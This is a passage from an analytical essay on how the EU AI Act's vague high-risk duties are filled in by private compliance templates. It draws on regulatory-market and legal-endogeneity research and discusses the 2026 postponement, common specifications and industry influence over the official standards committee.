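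Public bodies have the same shortage of staff and expertise. *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (2025), a review of 41 documents, lists municipalities among the organisations that struggle with the Act and calls for lighter frameworks they could use. It also reports a finding that ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist written by the Commission's expert group, overlooks 69% of known AI security vulnerabilities, so official checklists are evidently not always good ones.

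### Intermediaries and regulatory markets

Regulators have long relied on private go-betweens. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal call them *regulatory intermediaries*, actors such as auditors, certification companies and fair trade organisations that work with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to change how a regulated firm behaves. Their theory replaces the usual two-party relationship between regulator and firm with a chain from regulator to intermediary to firm. Regulators use intermediaries because they have skills or reach that the regulator lacks and can report back on which rules work badly.

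A template vendor fits this theory only partly. Like an intermediary, it translates the law for the firm, but the firm recruits it and the regulator may never have heard of it. It also has no channel for reporting its experience to the people who write the rules.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, extend the idea by proposing a market of private regulators under public control. They argue that governments lack the skill to turn legal goals into technical requirements quickly, which they call a technical deficit. Leaving the job to industry creates a democratic deficit, because private bodies then make choices about values without answering to the public.

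The government first sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Private regulators then develop ways to achieve that outcome, and must show that their approach meets the government's goal to get a licence. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. The government keeps auditing the results, and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if its customers fall short of the goal.

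For hiring software, the government might cap the difference in wrongful rejection rates between any two groups at 10 percentage points. To meet the cap, one private regulator might require retraining on better data, while another might monitor the tool continuously and send doubtful cases to a human. They could compete on how cheaply and smoothly they met it, but either would lose its licence if it tried to win customers by allowing a 20-point gap.

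This last condition is central to the model. Hadfield and Clark write, as they did in their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), that private regulators do not compete on how well they achieve public goals. The market for AI Act templates has competing sellers, but they are not licensed.

| | Regulatory market | Market for AI Act templates |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Government, as a number or a principle | Legislators, in general terms; vendors often add the numbers |
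| Who may sell | Firms with a government licence | Anyone |
| Whether firms must buy | Yes | No |
| What sellers compete on | Cost and efficiency | Cost, convenience and possibly leniency |
| Who tests the seller's method | Government, before licensing and afterwards | No public body |
| What a weak method costs the seller | Its licence | Any customers who notice |

Hadfield and Clark's theory therefore doesn't automatically support templates written by vendors. Their examples also suggest which parts of a template private authors can safely write. In 1836 the private Franklin Institute drew up safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats and killing people. Hadfield and Clark see no need for democratic oversight there, because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode. They consider technical standard-setting "simply inappropriate" for regulating discrimination,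 where people disagree about the goal. On this view, a vendor could reasonably specify how to keep logs from being altered, but it should not decide how many qualified women a hiring tool may wrongly reject.

### Privacy officers and a vague law

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) offers some evidence that firms can make good use of a vague law without licensed private regulators. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers at US companies, whom others in the field had identified as leaders. US privacy law was a patchwork at the time, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, often relied on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices.

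The privacy officers said specific legal rules set a minimum but did not drive most of their work. They could not predict what the FTC would object to next, so they tried to work out what customers would expect and to deal with problems early. State laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches made failures public and expensive. A growing profession also let the officers compare practices and gave them more standing inside their companies. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that a vague law, an active regulator and a capable profession had together produced more than box-ticking.

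Nine people is a small sample, and the method of choosing them favoured the best companies. They were also describing their own work, and the study did not test whether their customers' data was any safer. The study is weak evidence about ordinary firms with no privacy officer, which are the firms most likely to buy a template. The theory of *legal endogeneity*, which holds that organisations shape the meaning of the laws that govern them, is less favourable to such professionals.

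Even taken at face value, the findings only partly support templates. Uncertainty kept these officers thinking about what could go wrong, whereas a yes-or-no form gives its user a point at which to stop. A template that an experienced professional uses as a starting point would fit the study's account better than one that a busy engineer fills in alone.

No authority can enforce the AI Act's high-risk duties before December 2027. In autumn 2025, interviewees told Hacker and colleagues that many member states had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. European firms preparing for these duties have a vague law and a growing profession, but no enforcement record to learn from yet.

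### Whether vendors compete on leniency

The main objection to private templates is that the companies buying them usually want to pass. The provider of the invented CV tool can buy the lenient template, pass, and launch, or it can buy the one that caps the gap in wrongful rejections and spend months fixing the tool. If enough customers choose the lenient one, the stricter vendor has to relax its template or lose business.

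Reputation disciplines sellers when buyers can judge what they bought, but few can do so here. This weakens the defence that a vendor known for easy passes would lose its reputation, and with it the customers who need evidence that others will trust. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, told Hacker and colleagues that clients still had little expertise in the AI Act, especially in procurement. Some tenders asked suppliers to promise that a product met all present and future legal requirements that might apply. The study also found that clients tend to prefer large, established providers because they assume these are more compliant, so a vendor can earn that kind of reputation by being big, without having a strict template.

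Liability gives the buyer a better reason to want a strict template. The provider remains responsible under the Act whatever its template says. The review *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* puts the maximum fine for most violations at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. A firm that fears this fine wants to find its weaknesses before an authority does.

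How much a firm will pay for a stricter template depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose a stricter template would lead to €100,000 of extra testing and repairs, and the likely fine for the defect is €1 million. On cost alone, the template is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of a fine by more than 10 percentage points. Many firms will expect a smaller reduction for a self-assessed product that an authority might inspect years later, if at all. Some companies in the Bertelsmann study were already postponing full compliance until supervisors were in place, and one interviewee complained that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage.

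Liability puts less pressure on the vendor. A customer might sue over a bad template, but the chances of winning would depend on the contract and national law. Vendors can also word their promises carefully, as Microsoft does for Compliance Manager.

Accreditation, in which an official body checks the assessors, comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's licence. A notified body, for instance, can lose its authorisation. Kilian and colleagues also list an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, and a planned European one on the competence of AI auditors. But these rules apply to assessors, and a template's author needs no accreditation. An accredited auditor who checked the CV tool against the lenient template would correctly report two passes.

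To close this gap, an authority would have to approve the templates' content and check how the systems that passed them performed. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need enough technical expertise to evaluate private regulators, though they propose the model partly because governments lack it. Measuring results may be easier than prescribing methods, but for hiring software the authority would still have to decide which errors to count and how large a disparity to allow.

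## The case that templates become the law by default

A template that no authority has approved can still gain official standing if enough firms use it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the theory of legal endogeneity ("endogenous" means coming from within) to explain a similar process in US employment law. She argued that companies help determine what a law means, alongside legislators and courts. Some companies invent ways of complying, others copy them, and judges start to treat common practice as proof of compliance.

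If the theory holds for the AI Act, a vendor's 80% threshold could become the accepted meaning of "appropriate" accuracy even though no public body chose it.

### From a vague law to a defence in court

Edelman's main example is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employers from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics. The law does not define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) retraces Edelman's account of what employers did with this freedom.

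Personnel managers and company lawyers had to work out what the law required of their employers, and they came to see their task as reducing the risk of lawsuits. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and appointed diversity officers, though Title VII required none of these. They shared their ideas with colleagues elsewhere, so the same measures spread quickly across industries.

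Edelman calls such arrangements *symbolic structures*, because they signal that a company takes the law seriously whether or not they change who gets hired or promoted. A policy can be a useful first step, but a company can also write one and never enforce it, or appoint a diversity officer who has no power.

Managers then applied the law through these structures and recast it in business terms, which Edelman calls *managerialisation*. An employee with a complaint went to a diversity officer and perhaps an internal panel, where the employer's own staff decided whether discrimination had occurred. They might treat racism as a personality conflict. Some companies widened "diversity" to include styles of dress, which made it easier to be diverse without employing more black people or women.

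If the employee sued anyway, the employer's lawyers used the structures in its defence. At first judges only mentioned the structures. Later they treated them as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and eventually some judges accepted the mere existence of the structures as sufficient evidence that it had not.

In harassment law, grievance procedures that employers had adopted on their own initiative became part of a legal defence. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to hold that a grievance procedure automatically protects an employer, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped the bank. In 1998 the court formalised this suggestion. An employer could escape liability for some harassment if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct it, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures.

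### A thousand court opinions

Harassment law could be an exception, so Edelman, Krieger and three colleagues looked for the same pattern across employment discrimination cases in *When organizations rule* (2011). They analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same sample to examine who won in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015).

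The researchers searched the legal database Westlaw, which held about 51,000 opinions under the relevant laws, and took every fiftieth in order of date. If an opinion did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim, they moved on to the next one that did. They left out Supreme Court opinions. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of structure, from anti-discrimination policies to employee handbooks and plans for laying off staff.

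In the study, a judge *deferred* to a structure by treating it as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate. The students also counted deference if the judge called a structure adequate while describing facts that plainly showed otherwise, or admitted it was inadequate but relied on it anyway. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound because even minimal scrutiny kept a structure out of the count.

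Krieger and colleagues illustrate the definition with real cases. In 1984, a federal appeals court overturned a finding that a hospital had discriminated against a man because of his race. The hospital said it had dismissed him as part of a reduction in staff, but he was the only person to lose his job. The court held his failure to use the grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless".

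In a 2000 harassment case, the employer's policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor. The plaintiff's supervisor was the man she accused. The policy also gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects and still ruled for the employer, writing that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do."

By contrast, a court did not defer when a power company refused a woman a promotion, citing its rule against employing relatives. The judge checked how the company had applied the rule, found that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman. The researchers also did not count it as deference when a court examined a structure properly and found for the employer.

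Deference became more common over time. In the federal trial courts, 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s deferred to at least one structure, and by 1999 more than 35% did. In the appeals courts, no opinions in the study deferred before 1980, but almost 30% did by the mid-1990s. These figures are seven-year moving averages, which smooth out swings from year to year.

Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly. "Disparate treatment" cases are the main example of the second situation, because the employee must show that the employer intended to discriminate. Judges deferred even more often in these cases than in hostile work environment cases, where the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures legally relevant, so they were not simply following the Court's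 instructions.

### Whether deference decided the cases

Employees won at least part of their claim in 43% of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome, to see how deference related to winning. They adjusted for features such as the plaintiff's race and sex, the type of claim, the court and the year.

For each structure that a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything fell to about a third, so an even chance became about 25%. If the judge had instead examined the structure and found it adequate, an even chance would have become about 23%. A structure that nobody had examined therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

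Taking account of judges' politics did not weaken the link between deference and employer victories. It should have if conservative judges were deciding for the employer first and then mentioning its procedures to make the ruling look better. Deference went with a larger fall in employees' chances when the judge was liberal. By the study's estimates, when a judge defers to one structure, an employee's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 17% before a typical liberal judge and 33% before a typical conservative one.

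Krieger and colleagues found the link just as strong in 450 disparate treatment opinions on employers' motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to end a case without a trial. At that stage the judge must not draw inferences against the employee, so treating a grievance procedure as a sign that the employer is fair breaks the rule. The researchers doubt that many judges would break it deliberately. They suggest that judges use a mental shortcut, assuming that well-organised companies are rational and that rational companies do not discriminate.

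These checks make deliberate excuses a less likely explanation, but the regression does not measure how strong each employee's evidence was. If a case was weak, the judge might rule for the employer and also see no need to examine its procedures closely. Deference and employer victories would then occur together without either causing the other. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions cannot settle the direction of causation. They argue that the pattern does harm either way, because employers who read these rulings will conclude that ineffective structures protect them.

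### How the argument reached software

Compliance software can hide a legal interpretation from nearly everyone, whereas grievance procedures are at least visible to the employees who use them. Kenneth Bamberger, who co-wrote the favourable study of privacy officers with Deirdre Mulligan, warned about this in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), an article on the systems companies use to manage risk and regulation. A programmer has to interpret a legal requirement to code it. Managers and regulators then see the software's output and may not realise that it depends on somebody's legal judgement.

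Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, called the article essential reading after the global financial crisis. Its reviewer thought people debating financial reform put too much faith in new institutions and rules and gave too little attention to "private and obscure technologies". Bamberger's article is a legal analysis that explains how software could settle legal questions unnoticed, but it does not measure how often that happens.

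A dashboard that stays green because a hiring tool's selection ratio is 0.80 fits the description. The manager sees only the result, whereas a paper checklist would at least show the question.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to this kind of software in privacy law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products. Waldman also ran a survey, watched product demonstrations and followed the industry's conferences, webinars and blogs. The work drew on a related 20-month interview project.

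Waldman argues that every stage of Edelman's theory is visible in privacy law, though the process is incomplete and lawmakers could still reverse it. Vague duties, such as designing products with privacy in mind, let companies decide what they must do. Staff often describe the aim of compliance as protecting the company from litigation and investigation, and then produce training, audits and records that may do little for customers. Under some statutes and regulatory orders, having such measures already counts as evidence of compliance.

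This account qualifies the optimistic picture that Bamberger and Mulligan drew from interviews with leading privacy officers. Waldman accepts that many privacy officers work hard to protect customers, but he found in earlier research that engineers often made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. A conscientious privacy officer may therefore have less influence on the finished product than the engineers who build it.

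Waldman also argues that vagueness is only part of the problem. A clear rule can fail too, if it requires a procedure and a company can buy software to produce the paperwork. More detailed standards under the AI Act would make it easier for firms to know which documents to produce, but would not necessarily improve their systems. A standard that required a test of the system's performance would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

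Waldman's evidence is weaker than the court study on the most important step. Interviews and product demonstrations can show how vendors and privacy staff understand the law, but finding out how often regulators or courts accept that understanding would take something like Edelman's random sample of opinions. Waldman also met many of the interviewees at industry conferences, whose attendees may not be typical. The research took place between about 2017 and 2019, when the GDPR was new and regulators had made few decisions under it.

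### Does the theory fit the AI Act?

The court data come from one country and stop in 1999, so they cannot show what European authorities will do after 2027. Part of the rise in deference may also have come from more employers adopting grievance procedures. As more of these procedures appeared in court, judges had more opportunities to defer, so the share of deferential opinions could have risen even if judges treated each procedure as they had before.

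Judges may also have deferred more because employers' procedures had improved. Employers had three decades to learn how to handle complaints, and a judge in 1995 might reasonably have trusted a typical procedure more than a judge in 1970 would have. The researchers read court opinions but did not inspect workplaces, so they could not say how many of the structures worked. A judge may also have left a procedure unexamined because the employee's lawyer never challenged it.

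Krieger and colleagues reply with research on the structures themselves. Agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes were much more common but did little to raise those numbers. If structures vary this much, a judge has to check the one in question. But the reply also limits the theory, because some structures deserve credit. A template that required providers to measure wrongful rejections in each group and reduce them would resemble the agreements that worked.

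Authorities under the AI Act also differ from US judges in what they can observe. A US judge mostly sees the evidence that the two sides present, and has to infer what an employer intended. An authority can find a hiring tool inaccurate without proving intent. It can calculate the error rates, and Article 74 gives it access to the provider's documentation and to its training and test data. US judges deferred most when they had to rule on things they could not observe, so authorities should be less inclined to defer on accuracy than on, say, whether a provider's human oversight arrangements are good enough.

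An authority with the power to test a system may not use it. Krieger and colleagues attribute much deference to quick, intuitive judgement, which people correct only if they have the time, information and motivation. An official with a long queue of complaints and a file showing 132 completed controls will at least be short of time.

The biggest legal difference is that the European Commission reviews a harmonised standard before citing it, whereas US employment law had no official process for approving a grievance procedure in advance. US judges who deferred to these procedures were therefore trusting something no public body had reviewed. In the EU, providers who follow a cited standard get a presumption of conformity. This is also a kind of deference, but legislators chose it openly and an authority can rebut it. Once a cited standard covers a duty, providers will have a strong reason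 to switch to it from a private template.

This makes a simple repeat of what happened in the United States less likely, but private influence will remain because templates will be in use for months or years before most of the standards arrive. Companies that have built their processes around a template will want the standard to match it, and the largest are well represented on standards committees. If a standard adopted their existing practice and the Commission then cited it, their reading of the law would gain official force. Edelman's theory would fit that outcome reasonably well, although the change would happen in a committee with a public comment round instead of unnoticed in court opinions.

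Private templates are most likely to keep their influence in setting thresholds. If the coming standard on accuracy sets no acceptable level, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, providers will still need a number. They can easily adopt the default in a widely used product, and an authority with no figure of its own may find it hard to call the usual figure inappropriate. The Act also ties accuracy to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a provider could cite common practice as evidence of what that is.

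### What would show that it is happening

Suppose a qualified applicant from group B complains in 2028 that the CV-screening tool wrongly rejected her. The provider's file shows that the tool passed two tests, with 81% accuracy and a selection ratio of 0.80. If the authority closes the case because the provider tested for accuracy and fairness, it has deferred in Edelman's sense. It has also deferred if it notices that the tool rejects half the qualified people in group B and still accepts the testing as adequate. It has not deferred if it calculates the error rates, considers the gap and decides that the Act permits it, even if its decision is wrong.

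One such case would prove little. The theory holds only if each of its steps occurs in practice across many firms and authorities.

| Step | What would support the theory | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms interpret a vague duty | Providers settle on the same few tests, with no official source for them | Templates continue to differ widely |
| Structures signal compliance | Systems that pass do no better for the people they affect than systems that fail | Passing a template predicts better performance |
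| Managers recast the aim | Firms track readiness scores and leave known errors unfixed | Firms delay or change products because of what the template revealed |
| Authorities and courts defer | Decisions cite completed templates without examining the system, and do so more often over time | Authorities test systems and reject well-documented ones that perform badly |
| Private practice becomes official | Standards or guidance adopt vendors' tests without evidence that they work | Cited standards depart from the templates, and vendors rewrite them |

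Templates become the law only if authorities and courts defer to them. If authorities routinely reject the poor templates that firms rely on, the firms have misread the law and its meaning has not changed. Researchers could measure deference much as Edelman and colleagues did, by randomly sampling authorities' decisions and recording whether the authority examined the evidence behind the template in each case. They would need access to cases that authorities closed without action as well as those that ended in a fine, since deference would mostly appear in the closed ones.

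No such decisions on high-risk systems can exist before December 2027. An early absence of deference would not refute the theory, because US appeals courts showed none in the first 15 years of the sample. Common tests should spread among providers sooner, and researchers can already look for this by comparing the templates on sale.

Templates could also matter a great deal even if no authority defers to them. Most discrimination complaints in the United States never led to a judicial opinion. Krieger and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may discourage employees who have not used the company's grievance procedure from suing over sexual harassment, and studies of judicial opinions would miss those cases. Similarly, if nobody complains about the CV tool and no authority inspects it, the two tests in the provider's template will determine how it treats applicants. The legal meaning of "appropriate"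 would remain open, and an authority could enforce a stricter reading years later, but by then the tool would have turned away many qualified people.

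## Delaying the duties or having public bodies write the specifications

Firms need private templates most when they have a duty to meet and no official text that explains how. Legislators can delay the duty until an official text exists, or public bodies can write it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties and promised official forms and guides, but the new start dates do not depend on when the standards are ready, and most of the promised documents have no deadline.

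### The case for postponement

The legislators gave their reasons in recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The standards and the national arrangements for supervising AI and assessing conformity were late, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

Business groups added that firms should not be held responsible for duties nobody had defined. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises their positions. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted small firms to have both harmonised standards and official guidance before the high-risk rules applied. Two telecoms associations asked for the duties to start a full year after the standards arrived. Workday, which sells human resources software, supported the later date because companies "need finalized,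 harmonized standards to demonstrate compliance", according to *Happy Anniversary?* (2026), a post by the software trade association BSA.

The worry is fair. Suppose the duties had started in August 2026 and the provider of the hypothetical CV tool had tested it for overall accuracy and the selection ratio. An authority could later decide that the provider should have compared wrongful rejections, and fine it for choosing the wrong tests.

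But the coming standard on accuracy will probably not set an acceptable level, so waiting for it would still leave firms without a threshold to meet. The case for delay is therefore weakest for thresholds, where firms are most uncertain.

The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so nobody weighed those savings against the harm to people the duties would have protected.

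### Whether the new dates depend on the standards

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. The duties would apply to Annex III systems, such as hiring software, six months after the Commission confirmed that these tools were ready, and to AI in Annex I products twelve months after. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

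This mechanism could bring the duties forward but could not push them past the final dates. If the Commission had declared the compliance tools ready on 1 February 2027, the provider of the CV tool would have had to comply from 1 August 2027. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the provider's deadline. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the Commission could have relied on common specifications or guidance instead of finished standards. CADE objected that firms would be preparing for a "moving target".

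Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act negotiations for the European Parliament, described a worse problem in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025). She wrote that a company in this position would do its best to delay the standards further, to get the latest possible date. Some companies could have done so, since their staff sit on the committee that writes the standards.

Among industry groups, SMEunited wanted to keep the link to the standards, while CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates. The legislators chose fixed dates. Under the amended Article 113, the duties start on the two final dates whether or not the standards are ready. This removes the incentive that worried Caroli, because a company can no longer gain time by slowing down a standard.

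It also means the gap can recur. If the standards on data or human oversight are still unfinished in December 2027, providers of hiring software will have to comply without them, just as they would have in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 40 that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time". But recitals only help to interpret a law, and the regulation sets no consequence if the Commission is late.

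Legislators could postpone the duties again. The first postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, so a firm may put off preparing in the hope of another. If none came, the firm would have to assemble its evidence in a hurry and would probably buy whatever template was on sale.

### Objections to the delay

One group of critics thinks the delay was unnecessary. Caroli argues that standards are "not legally necessary" for the Act to apply, because firms can show compliance in other ways. European law often applies without technical standards, as when employers have to obey anti-discrimination law without one to tell them how. The Act does need national authorities to enforce it, and Caroli considered the member states' slowness in setting these up a more substantial cause of the problem than the late standards.

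The delay also leaves people without the AI Act's protections for longer. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that some experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the delay. Niestadt lists the European consumer organisation BEUC among the opponents, and notes that non-governmental organisations and members of the public disputed the need for a new timetable during the consultation. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects in 2027 can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law, but the provider will not yet have a duty under the AI Act to test the tool's accuracy or keep documentation that an authority could inspect.

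The exemption for systems already on the market extends the delay's effect well beyond 2027. A CV tool launched in June 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but it can now stay on sale indefinitely without complying, provided its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to the delay from the opposite position, arguing that the Act demands too much and that new dates cannot fix faults in its design. Like Bisconti and Galisai, Raposo doubts that one standard can suit every sector, and points out that few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws together. A provider who lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it when the postponed duties begin, and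 Raposo expects this uncertainty to favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time".

Raposo and BEUC would want very different laws, but both give reasons to doubt that time alone will help. The extra time is useful if the standards bodies and national authorities finish their work before it runs out. The standards bodies had already missed two deadlines when legislators chose the new dates.

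Postponing the duties means that firms cannot yet break the high-risk rules by relying on a bad private template, but it also gives vendors sixteen more months to establish their templates. Firms are still preparing, and until the standards exist they need something else to work from. Workday said the extra time "should not mean pausing preparation", and BSA reported a similar attitude among its other members.

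### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act already lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications for the essential requirements when standards are missing. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. Unlike a standard, a common specification is a legal act of the Commission.

The Commission can use this power only under certain conditions. It must first have asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways:

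- no standards body accepted it;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirement, and the Commission must not expect one "within a reasonable period". The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft.

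The missed August 2025 deadline appears to satisfy the condition about late standards. The only cited standard, EN 18286, is no obstacle because it does not cover the essential requirements. The difficult condition is the "reasonable period", which the Act does not define. The logging standard is scheduled for publication in May 2027, so the Commission could say that it expects to cite a standard soon, and could repeat this if the date slipped.

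Before it had cited any AI Act standard, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a written reply that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", because the standards process reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and social groups. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In July 2026 the legislators still listed common specifications among the useful support tools, but did not require any.

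Providers of biometric systems lose most from this choice, because common specifications would let them assess their own products and guidance will not. For hiring software, the main benefit of common specifications would be a public decision on thresholds. The Commission could propose a limit on the gap in wrongful rejections, and member states would have to vote on it. This would partly meet Hadfield and Clark's objection to private rules on discrimination, because public officials would be responsible for the decision.

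A common specification might not contain a number, however, because the Commission might find none that suits every use. It could also be short-lived, since Article 41 requires the Commission to repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. Firms might then have to redo their work.

### Official guides and forms

Most of the public documents the amended Act provides for have less legal force than common specifications. The table summarizes the Act's provisions on each.

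| Document | Intended users | Legal effect | Deadline in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications (Article 41) | Providers | Presumption of conformity | None; adoption is optional |
| Guidelines on the high-risk requirements (Article 96) | Providers and deployers | Guidance only | None |
| Guidelines on overlaps with product laws (Article 96) | Makers of regulated products | Guidance only | 1 August 2027 |
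| Simplified documentation form (Article 11) | Small and medium-sized firms, small mid-caps | Notified bodies must accept the form | None |
| Questionnaire on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Certain deployers | Helps with a required assessment | None |
| National guides, such as AESIA's (Article 70) | Especially smaller firms | Guidance only | None |

The guidelines on high-risk requirements come closest to what template vendors sell. They are meant to explain how to apply Articles 8 to 15 in practice, as well as the duties along the supply chain, and the Digital Omnibus added deployers' duties to their scope. A separate set of guidelines, which the original Act required by 2 February 2026, covers which systems count as high-risk. In August 2026 the engineering software company Bentley Systems was still calling for sound guidance on this, warning that a broad reading of "high-risk" would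 delay the use of AI in infrastructure.

The simplified documentation form is for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger companies called small mid-caps. It will cover everything in Annex IV, but in less detail. A firm may write full documentation instead, but any simplified version must use the Commission's form. This form would replace vendors' documentation forms for many customers, but not vendors' tests, because it only simplifies how a firm records accuracy and the firm must still decide how to measure it.

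Notified bodies must accept the form, which gives it an official standing that no private template has. But providers of hiring software assess themselves, so no notified body will read their forms. The amended Act does not require a market surveillance authority to accept a completed form as sufficient, and the authority could still find the tool inaccurate.

The questionnaire under Article 27(5) is for deployers that must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The EU's AI Office must produce the questionnaire, including an automated version,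 and let deployers refer to a data protection assessment they have already done. A city council that screens job applicants with the CV tool would need to make this assessment, but most private employers would not.

National authorities can publish guidance sooner. For example, the guide to accuracy from Spain's AESIA could help the provider of the CV tool deal with the margin of error around its 81% figure. But an authority in another member state could take a different view, and if many authorities write their own guides, firms may face conflicting official readings as well as conflicting private ones. Under the Act, national authorities are to take the Commission's guidance into account, which is hard before the Commission has issued it.

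### Who writes the official standards

Preferring official standards to private templates makes sense only if industry has less control over the official ones. The main evidence against this assumption is *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The standards bodies do not publish the membership of JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act standards, so the group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members.

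Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate members represented European companies, but a few large US firms had several members each, including Microsoft and IBM with four current employees each.

The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the corporate share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing 57 worked in industry or consulting, to about 68%, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions their membership online, but consultants looking for clients may advertise it more than civil servants do.

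The Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share of the participants. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it said that a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or industry's experts may have been less likely to answer. Some "independents" may also be people whom Corporate Europe Observatory would count as consultants. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's reply gives no response rate.

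Influence also depends heavily on factors other than headcount. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries agreed with each other and turned out to have the same manager. The four EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote. Two of the 89 members of the British national committee came from civil society.

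An official on another national committee said that at most five people actually write a standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explained that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the standard from the start. A private template could enter an official standard in a similar way.

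Outsiders have some power. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Large technology companies also failed to get ISO/IEC 42001 adopted as the standard on quality management, although an expert who took part says they pushed hard for it. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because its idea of risk centres on the organisation rather than on people's health, safety and rights. The committee wrote a different standard, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

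The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that writing technical specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It rejected a proposal to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Its officials attend JTC 21 meetings as observers but do not draft or vote. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with their level of technical detail. The Commission also decided to assess the finished AI standards with its own staff instead of the outside consultants it has often used.

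CEN and CENELEC's reply to the Ombudsman, which the Commission attached to its own, addresses openness but not who dominates the committee. The two bodies pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that they have publicised the AI work more than usual, with a website and a newsletter. However, their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standardisation and refers to the bodies' code of conduct, which bars participants from revealing who else took part, or whom those people work for, without consent, unless the official minutes include it.

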